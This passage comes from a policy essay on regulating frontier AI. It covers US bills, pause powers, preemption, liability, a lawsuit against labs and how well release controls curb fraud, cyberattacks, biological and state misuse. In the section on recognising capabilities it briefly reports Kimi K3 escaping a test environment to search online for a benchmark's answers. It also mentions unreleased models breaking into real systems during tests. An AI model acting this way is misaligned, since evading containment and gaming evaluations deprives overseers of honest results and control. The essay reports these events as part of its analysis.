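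Two other definitions are harder to defend. Catastrophic risk excluded "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so verifiers would not have had to examine lawful government surveillance, the kind of use Anthropic and the Defense Department fought over. The regulator could also raise the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers, but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some would fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them under it.

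### How a power to pause a release would work

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can take over a simulated company network. A well-designed power to pause the release would involve roughly these steps:

1. Before any model reaches this stage, the agency publishes a threshold and lets the public comment on it.
2. The developer notifies the agency that it plans to deploy a model and gives the testers access, including to a version without safeguards.
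3. The testers measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up.
4. The agency compares the results with the threshold. It then lets the release go ahead, sets conditions such as restricted access, or orders a pause.
5. The developer receives written reasons for any pause, can correct the problem and request a new test, and can appeal to a court. A judge examines secret evidence in private.
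6. The pause ends on a fixed date unless the agency justifies an extension.

None of the three bills follows this list exactly. Licensing and a power to block have very different results when the agency makes no decision. Suppose developers finish 30 models in a year, and the agency has enough staff to test ten. Under licensing, the other 20 would have to wait, while under a power to block, companies could release them without a government test, even if some were dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar point about the earlier blueprint, saying its requirement would be effective only if the agency could keep pace with new releases.

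Congress could require approval only for models above a test threshold, or for open weights. Other models could be released after a short waiting period unless the agency objected. This would reserve the strictest rule for the releases that are hardest to reverse.

### Objections to licensing

The main constitutional objection to licensing is that it might restrict speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules for it were unconstitutional, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer that publishes open weights could make the same argument.

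Courts haven't settled whether the argument that source code is protected speech extends to AI models. People can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way. The argument is weaker still for a hosted model, because the company sells a service and publishes nothing a customer could study. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

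Even if the objection succeeded, it might not rule out licensing altogether. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there. A licensing law for AI could include the same safeguards, but officials could then no longer keep a model off the market by not answering, as they could under the simplest form of licensing.

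Licensing also faces objections from administrative law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to show clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. This is a serious obstacle to licensing models by presidential order, but a much smaller one if a statute plainly creates the power. Since 2024 judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A vague word such as "unacceptable" would invite years of lawsuits, so Congress would do better to define the danger in the statute.

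The Constitution also limits how much government power Congress can give to private bodies, so it would be safer for the verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts to advise the agency and leave the final decision to it.

Ordinary American administrative law would let a developer ask a court to overturn a pause that was arbitrary or broke the statute. This would be an improvement on export controls, which mostly escape such review. But a person who feared becoming a victim of misuse would find it much harder to challenge a model's approval, because courts usually require a concrete injury. Congress could partly correct this imbalance by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for approving a model as well as for refusing one.

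All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive against Anthropic. The president can fire its secretary at will. A statute would make it harder to punish a company the president dislikes, because officials would have to show that the company's model had exceeded a published limit. It would do less to stop officials from too easily approving a model from a company the president favors, because that company wouldn't sue.

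### Federal preemption of state laws

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Congress can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. For AI companies, a weak federal law with a ceiling could be better than no federal law, because it would override the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

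In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump tried to discourage such laws by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but an agency can override state laws with valid regulations if Congress has given it the authority.

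In June 2026, Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good.

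The two sponsors narrowed the ban when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the ban now covered only the catastrophic risks the bill addressed, and left states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

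A single national standard has advantages. A state can't easily assess classified evidence about biological weapons, and a small developer would find it very hard to comply with 50 separate approval systems. But existing state laws mostly require disclosure and audits, and they are the only American rules of this kind while Congress debates. State laws would also limit the harm if a future Congress weakened a federal standard.

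### What a victim must prove

A court can order a developer to compensate someone its model has harmed, which may also encourage the company to prevent the next case. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to run a romance scam and the victim loses $40,000. In an ordinary negligence case against the developer, the victim would have to prove four things:

1. The developer owed people like the victim a duty to take reasonable care.
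2. It failed to do so, for example by ignoring clear signs of fraud on an account.
3. That failure caused the loss.
4. The law recognises the loss as one for which the developer must pay.

In court, marginal risk becomes a question of causation. If the criminal could easily have run the same scam with an older model, the developer can argue that better safeguards would not have prevented the loss. It can also blame the criminal, whose deliberate act came between the chatbot and the loss. This second defence is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, and AI companies have described many such crimes in their own safety reports.

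To hold a developer liable, a victim first has to find out which model the criminal used. The provider of a hosted model may have a record, but the victim of a scammer who ran an open model at home will probably never know. Few people would pay for an investigation over a $40,000 loss. In a catastrophe, the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. If an attack caused $100 billion of damage and the developer was worth $20 billion, the company would stand to lose at most a fifth of what the victims lost. Mandatory insurance could cover some of the difference.

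The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This wording seems to fit a model that breaks into a company's network on its own initiative better than one that follows a criminal's instructions, so the clause may address loss of control more than misuse. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software and make it easier to claim for injury or damaged property. They don't cover purely financial losses, the kind most fraud victims suffer.

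### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity.

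Two months earlier, Public Citizen had signed a letter to Senate leaders from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of strong state laws. Congress passed nothing in the meantime, so a lawsuit was one of the few ways left to press for a halt.

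California's unfair competition law requires private claimants to show that they themselves lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a nonprofit may be able to meet that test if it diverted staff and resources to deal with a threat to its mission. The claimants must also show that the companies' conduct is unlawful, unfair or deceptive. One common test of unfairness weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness, so the companies would cite medical and scientific benefits.

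The leaders' warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew of a serious risk. They don't prove that a particular practice was unlawful or that it cost these nonprofits money. A chief executive can both warn of a danger and argue that a careful company should stay at the frontier to manage it.

Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to order a halt to development, because the court would have to decide which models are too advanced, what research may continue and when to lift the ban. Legislatures are still debating those questions, and California courts sometimes decline cases that would require them to make complex economic policy. The suit may achieve more by forcing the companies to hand over internal documents, if it reaches discovery. It could also persuade legislators to settle the question themselves.

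### Elections, money and a divided Congress

Americans broadly want the government to act on AI. Hashim and colleagues report that voters in a poll for their publication wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. But in Anthropic's 2025 survey, far more people wanted the government to be involved than trusted the federal government to make the decisions. People who want rules but distrust the federal government might support the idea of a regulator but oppose any particular regulator.

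Congress has passed a law against one kind of AI misuse. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2. The victims were easy to identify, and the law punished offenders without delaying any company's next model. But popular causes don't always advance quickly. In August, the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed a bill against AI impersonation for fraud as introduced.

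Laws on frontier models have met more resistance, partly because their supporters disagree. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the Great American AI Act (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

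In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in the 2028 election to far exceed what both sides spent on the 2026 midterms.

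Rival donors give politicians who favour regulation some protection, which is better than having all the money on one side. But the big donors on both sides have a financial stake in AI, and a company's public position doesn't always match the bill it wants. Anthropic had publicly proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous releases. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

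The November elections somewhat improved the bills' prospects, because Democrats sponsor or co-sponsor all three and will control Congress from January 2027. They would still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and two thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto. The bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

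Voters can reward candidates who support AI rules, but they can't use one vote to choose between government testers and private verifiers, or between licensing and a power to block. Congress has to settle those details, and it learns little about what voters want on them from an election won on living costs or immigration. Elections could still help if members of Congress expected to lose votes for failing to act. A member who expects attack advertisements for supporting a bill, and no complaints for letting it die, has little reason to support it.

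## Which misuses control over deployment can prevent

A public authority can prevent a misuse by stopping a model's release only if the misuser needs that model. A fraudster who wants a fluent email can get one from many older models, while someone who wants to take over a well-protected network may depend on the few most capable ones. Controlling deployment is therefore more useful against some misuses than others, and its usefulness also depends on what else society can do to stop each one.

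### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell use their Misuse Chain to show where society can intervene. In this chain, a person obtains the means to do harm, uses them, causes the harm and perhaps faces a response. In a covert propaganda campaign, for example, an AI company can refuse to write the posts. A social network can demand identification or a small fee for each account, because the posts are useless without accounts that look real. If the posts appear anyway, the network can label them or stop recommending them. Afterwards, a government can punish the culprits or change the rules they exploited.

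In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student revealed that GPT-2 had written them. Partly in response, the US government's website for public comments now makes commenters prove that they are human.

Controls on deployment apply early, before anyone knows what a particular user will do. Police and banks act later, when they can see what somebody has done, so they are less likely to affect innocent people. For this reason, Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later measures where those work. An early measure can make a later one more effective, as when a provider's logs help the police find a scammer.

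### Weighing harm prevented against benefit lost

Anderljung and Hazell express the Misuse-Use Tradeoff as a formula. In plain words, it is:

harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = value ratio × targetedness ratio

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ benefit per legitimate use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught legitimate use)

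A result above 1 means that the harm a restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys. Anderljung and Hazell gave no figures and left the estimates to later research. The figures below are invented, except for the scam filter's success and error rates, which are those of a tool OpenAI made in 2023 to recognise AI-written text.

| | Filter on scam emails | Filter on toxic molecules |
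|---|---|---|
| Misuses per legitimate use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm per misuse; benefit per legitimate use | $20; $0.50 | $50 million; $1,000 |
| Value ratio | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Misuses caught; legitimate uses caught | 26%; 9% | 90%; 1% |
| Harm or benefit lost when the filter catches someone | 100%; 100% | 50%; 10% |
| Targetedness ratio | 2.9 | 450 |
| Harm prevented per $1 of benefit lost | $0.12 | $225 |

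The example assumes that half of the poisoners the filter blocks find another way, and that most of the scientists it blocks get permission to continue. Even if the result for the toxin filter were a hundred times too high, the filter would still be worth having.

The scam filter does badly because it judges each message separately. Suppose the provider instead investigated only accounts that produced hundreds of suspicious messages, and this caught half of the scams but only one legitimate message in 1,000. The measure would then prevent $20 of harm for every dollar of benefit lost.

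### Phishing and toxins

Anderljung and Hazell think restricting a capability is most likely to be justified when measures later in the chain are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. They apply this to the design of poisons and to spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message for a particular person.

Measures that act after a message is written can do a lot against spear phishing. An email program can flag a message from an address that imitates one of the recipient's contacts, whoever wrote the text. Holding back the best models would achieve little. In 2018 researchers built a phishing program on a much simpler kind of model, and it sent tailored messages on Twitter far faster than a person could. In a small test, people clicked on its links about as often as on a person's. Anderljung and Hazell would still have providers investigate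 repeat offenders, but think better screening of messages may do more.

A chemical attack is much harder to defend against because the attacker can choose from a huge number of targets, and punishment would come after people had died. A developer could also target its restrictions by keeping a drug-discovery model on its own computers, blocking molecules above a set toxicity and exempting approved researchers who work on treatments. However, the two researchers whose model produced 40,000 toxic molecules in 2021 used public data and software, so a skilled group could build its own. Anderljung and Hazell still see value in reducing the number of people who could do this, but they expect screening orders at chemical suppliers to matter more.

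### Five premises

One can support democratic control because it is fair to the people who bear the risk. The claim that it also reduces misuse needs five further premises:

1. A public authority can recognise a dangerous capability before release.
2. Misusers depend on a model that the authority can reach.
3. The authority can act in time.
4. Having to answer to the public improves the authority's choices.
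5. The harm it prevents is greater than the benefit lost, including the benefit to defenders.

Each premise can be partly true. An authority that reaches only half of the models attackers use may still prevent some attacks.

### Recognising a dangerous capability

Government testers can now measure a model's hacking skill before its weights are published. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, opened its model Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Two government institutes, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, tested the model together before then. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the latest frontier models in hacking skill.

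A single assessment can't cover everything. Anderljung and Hazell warn that general-purpose models have too many uses for testers to foresee them all. Kimi K3 had scored low for hacking skill, but in August it escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Other misuses vary in how easily testers can recognize a model capable of them. Anyone can see whether an image model's fakes of real people look convincing. Testers can grade a model's answers about biological weapons, but they can't yet say how much good answers raise the chance of an attack. Fraud and propaganda require hardly any special capability that testers could detect, because every chatbot can write a persuasive message.

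### Open weights and foreign models

Misusers often don't need a model that their own or their victims' government can control. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

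Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, or, with enough computing power, train the missing skills back into Kimi. This restraint was unusual for an open release, but it probably prevented few attacks.

Moonshot wrote that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Any developer whose model is weaker than the best closed models meets that standard, so a company could keep publishing increasingly dangerous models as long as another developer stayed ahead.

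The further open models trail closed ones, the longer a restriction on closed models can help. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated this gap on 3 December by finding the first public closed model to reach an open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

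Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, so public tests may make open models look better than they are. Kimi K3.1 Pro also trailed further in hacking than in general ability. In AISI's simulated networks, it matched a closed model from June, about five months older. The removed training data may explain some of that difference, although the two comparisons use different tests.

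A national ban on open weights would have a limited effect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. A ban on American releases would now remove the American model Ergo, but anyone could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more capable. The government could also forbid Americans to use Kimi, but this would keep hardly any criminals from using it, although law-abiding companies would stop.

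The case for an approval rule is stronger if the rule covers only the most capable open models. Mozilla's examples of open AI's benefits include speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses disease in cassava plants without an internet connection. These models are far too small to reach a sensible threshold for approval. But some benefits depend on highly capable models. Moonshot argues, for example, that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines.

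### Stolen and unauthorised access

People whom a provider would refuse may still gain access to its models. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of its launch, and the attackers whom Britain's cybersecurity agency observed in autumn 2026 bought access to closed models from illegal resellers. A provider can cut off these users once it notices them. An authority could help by requiring providers to check identities, keep records and report break-ins, so that a customer expelled by one company couldn't simply move to another.

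A provider cannot cut off a thief who has copied a model's weights. Restricting a model may make theft more tempting, because a stolen copy is worth most when no similar model is on sale. An authority that keeps models off the market therefore also has to make sure that developers guard them against theft. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to do this.

### Acting in time

The US government took Claude Fable 5 offline within hours, which shows that an authority can act quickly against a hosted model in its own country. It has much less opportunity to act against an open release from abroad. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out twelve days after the model was announced, which is enough time for some testing but very little for negotiating with another government.

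Even when an authority can only delay a dangerous capability, defenders can use the time to fix software. But attackers can learn from the fixes, and open models now make that easier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM 5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack it. Firefox's makers had not yet sent those fixes to users. Software makers who publish fixes before delivering them now give attackers a head start that used to take considerable skill to exploit.

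A software maker could reduce this risk by publishing a fix and delivering it at the same time. Even so, four months of restricted access would be less useful for medical equipment that a technician must update in person than for a browser that updates itself.

### Whether answering to the public improves decisions

A company loses little when a stranger falls for a scam written with its model. Legislators hear from the victim, so they have a reason to count losses that don't appear in the company's accounts. For example, the US Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50. Congress reduced this kind of misuse by giving banks a reason to invest in security, without deciding who could have a credit card.

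In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that the organisation deploying an AI system should make most decisions about what it does, because that organisation knows the circumstances and bears the consequences. Wang, who promotes a system for managing such decisions, accepts stronger control over frontier capabilities. The principle makes sense for a bank whose own AI agent might move money by mistake, but it fails for misuse, because when a scammer deploys a model, the victims bear the consequences.

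Public scrutiny can also make restrictions less effective. Anderljung and Hazell observe that restrictions often work best when people don't know the details, much as speed cameras work better when drivers don't know where they are. An authority that published how it detects suspicious accounts would show criminals how to avoid detection. But tax authorities keep their methods of finding fraud secret even though the tax law is public. An AI authority could publish its thresholds and its reasons for each decision, and show its detection methods only to a court or a parliamentary committee.

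No public authority has reviewed enough AI releases for anyone to compare its record with the companies' own. The American decisions of 2026 are a poor test because officials made most of them without published rules. Accountability would plausibly help most with common harms such as fraud, where voters can see the results and complain. With a catastrophe that has never happened, voters may tolerate an authority's inaction until it is too late, or reward restrictions that look tough but achieve little.

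### Benefits lost and months gained

Despite its weaknesses, the estimate by Anterola and colleagues roughly indicates how much harm a delay could avoid. They put the added cybercrime from a public model as capable as Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion a year. If every developer at that level withheld its model until an open model caught up, the delay would avoid at most about $23 billion of harm with a four-month lead, or $12 billion with a 64-day lead. With their lowest baseline, the four-month figure falls to $4.5 billion. Delaying each new generation of models would bring another saving of this kind.

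One would have to subtract from that what the public loses by waiting. Millions of programmers would do without a better tool for those months, and some of them would have used it to fix security flaws. Restricted access keeps part of this benefit by admitting the defenders who protect the most people. It does less for a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program and has never heard of the scheme. By this calculation, a short restriction with a broad access list is better than a long one with a narrow list, at least for hacking.

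The balance is different for biological weapons. Only a few people need detailed answers about dangerous pathogens for their work, and a provider can vet them individually. Blocking such answers for everybody else does little harm, so the restriction could be worthwhile even if a model is very unlikely to make an attack possible.

### Models used only inside a company

Companies use some of the most capable models before releasing them. MacCarthy and Beier point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (2026) that the models that broke into real systems during tests in summer 2026 had not yet been released. An authority with power only over releases would have had nothing to approve or refuse. MacCarthy and Beier also cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong.

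Those incidents were accidents, but a release rule would also fail to cover deliberate misuse of an unreleased model, such as an employee using it to rob the company's customers or a chief executive using it to spy on a competitor. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2026), Toh argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors".

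Controls on internal use could be quite well targeted, because inspectors would have only a handful of companies to visit and ordinary users would notice nothing. An authority could require a company to record what its staff do with models that lack safeguards, and to have a second person approve dangerous work. Inspectors would need to see the records, because a company is unlikely to report misuse by its own chief executive. Companies would object that inspections slow research and expose trade secrets. One of the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but someone would then have to monitor how the government used its access.

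### Governments as misusers

Surveillance used to require a large staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a government wanted to read the messages of a million people who each send 50 a day, and one officer could read 2,000 a day. It would need 25,000 officers, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. A language model could do the reading on rented computers, so a state with AI could watch a whole minority instead of a few suspects.

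Control over public releases does almost nothing to prevent governments from using AI for surveillance. A security agency can be an approved customer, use a special version of a closed model or run an open one on its own machines, so it doesn't need to deceive the provider or get round a safeguard. Toh's point about closed doors applies to governments at least as much as to AI companies, because a government can also classify the records. If the authority that reviews models answers to the president who wants the surveillance, its approval offers no protection.

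Different institutions have to control the state's use of AI. A legislature can forbid agencies from searching people's messages in bulk and require them to disclose which AI systems they use. A court can require a warrant for each target, and an independent inspector can check the logs. These protections depend on the government being willing to obey them. If it isn't, a developer that refuses to supply the system may delay the abuse, but only until the agency finds another supplier or a good enough open model.

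Cloud companies could also refuse to serve customers who misuse AI. Anderljung and Hazell mention growing calls for these companies to check whether customers use their computers to violate human rights. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have indicated that United Nations principles on business and human rights inform their practices. This commitment is voluntary, however, and a state with its own data centres does not need cloud companies.

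### Chip controls and international agreement

When a foreign government misuses AI, outsiders can't rely on that country's courts. Anderljung and Hazell think this partly explains the US controls on AI chips for China. American officials probably couldn't prevent Chinese surveillance at a later stage, so they tried to limit the computing power available for it.

Chip controls restrict beneficial uses along with harmful ones, because the same chips can run a surveillance system or a hospital's diagnostic software. The controls therefore affect Chinese patients, who had no say in American law. They also can't remove systems that already work, such as the face recognition used against the Uyghurs. But they might limit how many messages a state can process with a large language model, since each message takes some computing power.

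Four years after the controls began, the Chinese company Moonshot published a model that was two months behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, so this doesn't prove they failed. But Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the company got around the controls.

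An international agreement would address the limited reach of national laws more directly. It would need only a few members at first, because nearly all the leading developers are in the US and China. The two countries appear to share an interest in keeping hacking tools from criminals. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed banning the export of 14 technologies, including AI that generates malicious code, according to AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). Baptista adds that the draft, which is open for public comment, would also restrict AI tools that search for software flaws. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can also write attack code.

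Open weights are probably the most promising subject for an agreement. Each government could promise that its developers wouldn't publish a model that scores above an agreed level on tests of hacking or biological skill. Verification would be unusually easy, since anyone could download a published model and test it. But other governments would discover a violation only after the release, when nobody could undo it. Governments would therefore have to share test results in advance, as the British and American institutes did with each other for Kimi K3.

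An agreement on secret state use would be at least as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention, because an AI system is easier to hide than a weapons laboratory. Intelligence agencies also want hacking tools for themselves. By 2023, when Anderljung and Hazell wrote, international talks on weapons that kill without a human decision had largely stalled, partly because a ban would have limited governments rather than criminals.

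### Other defences and punishment

Some defences work whichever model an attacker used. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening is useful only if a customer who is refused can't turn to a less careful supplier, so a law that binds every supplier is better than voluntary screening. Social networks can block known abuse images by matching them against digital fingerprints, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so the networks need other software to recognise it, and that software makes more mistakes.

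The table rates how much each kind of measure could reduce six misuses. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far. "User checks" covers identity checks, monitoring and account removal.

| Misuse | Control of release | User checks | Downstream defences | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Weak: older models already write convincing messages | Moderate: one account that writes thousands of scams stands out | Strong: banks can hold suspicious payments, whoever wrote the message | Weak: many scammers work abroad |
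| Sexual images | Moderate: it could hold back better video models, but people already have image generators | Moderate: hosted services can refuse requests and help police trace offenders | Moderate: platforms can remove images, though often after others have seen them | Moderate: the law is clear, but anonymous offenders are hard to find |
| Propaganda | Weak: operators lack readers more than they lack text | Weak: operators can hide their location and identity | Moderate: platforms can close fake accounts, but not a front organisation | Weak: governments protect their own operators |
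| Cyberattack | Moderate: it gives defenders months until open models catch up | Moderate: vetting stops many attackers, but not those with stolen accounts | Strong: a repair blocks attacks with any model, once users install it | Weak: states and foreign criminals are hard to arrest |
| Biological attack | Potentially strong: nobody can undo an epidemic, but the risk that models add is uncertain | Strong: few people need the dangerous answers, so a provider can vet them | Strong: an attacker still needs materials that suppliers can refuse to sell | Weak: it comes after the deaths, and some attackers expect to die |
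| State abuse | Weak: the state may control the authority or run its own model | Weak: the agency is a legitimate customer | Moderate: courts and inspectors can stop it if the government obeys them | Weak: governments seldom prosecute their own officials |

The ratings could change quickly. If open models fell two years behind, control of release would become much more valuable against cyberattacks. If an open model gave novices substantial help with biological weapons, control of later releases would lose most of its value, and society would have to rely on suppliers and public health.

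Someone also has to pay for downstream defences. If an AI company makes it easier to attack a small hospital's old computers, the hospital will struggle to afford new ones. A legislature could pay for them from general taxes or by charging the companies whose models add to the risk, and it could do either without deciding which models those companies may release.
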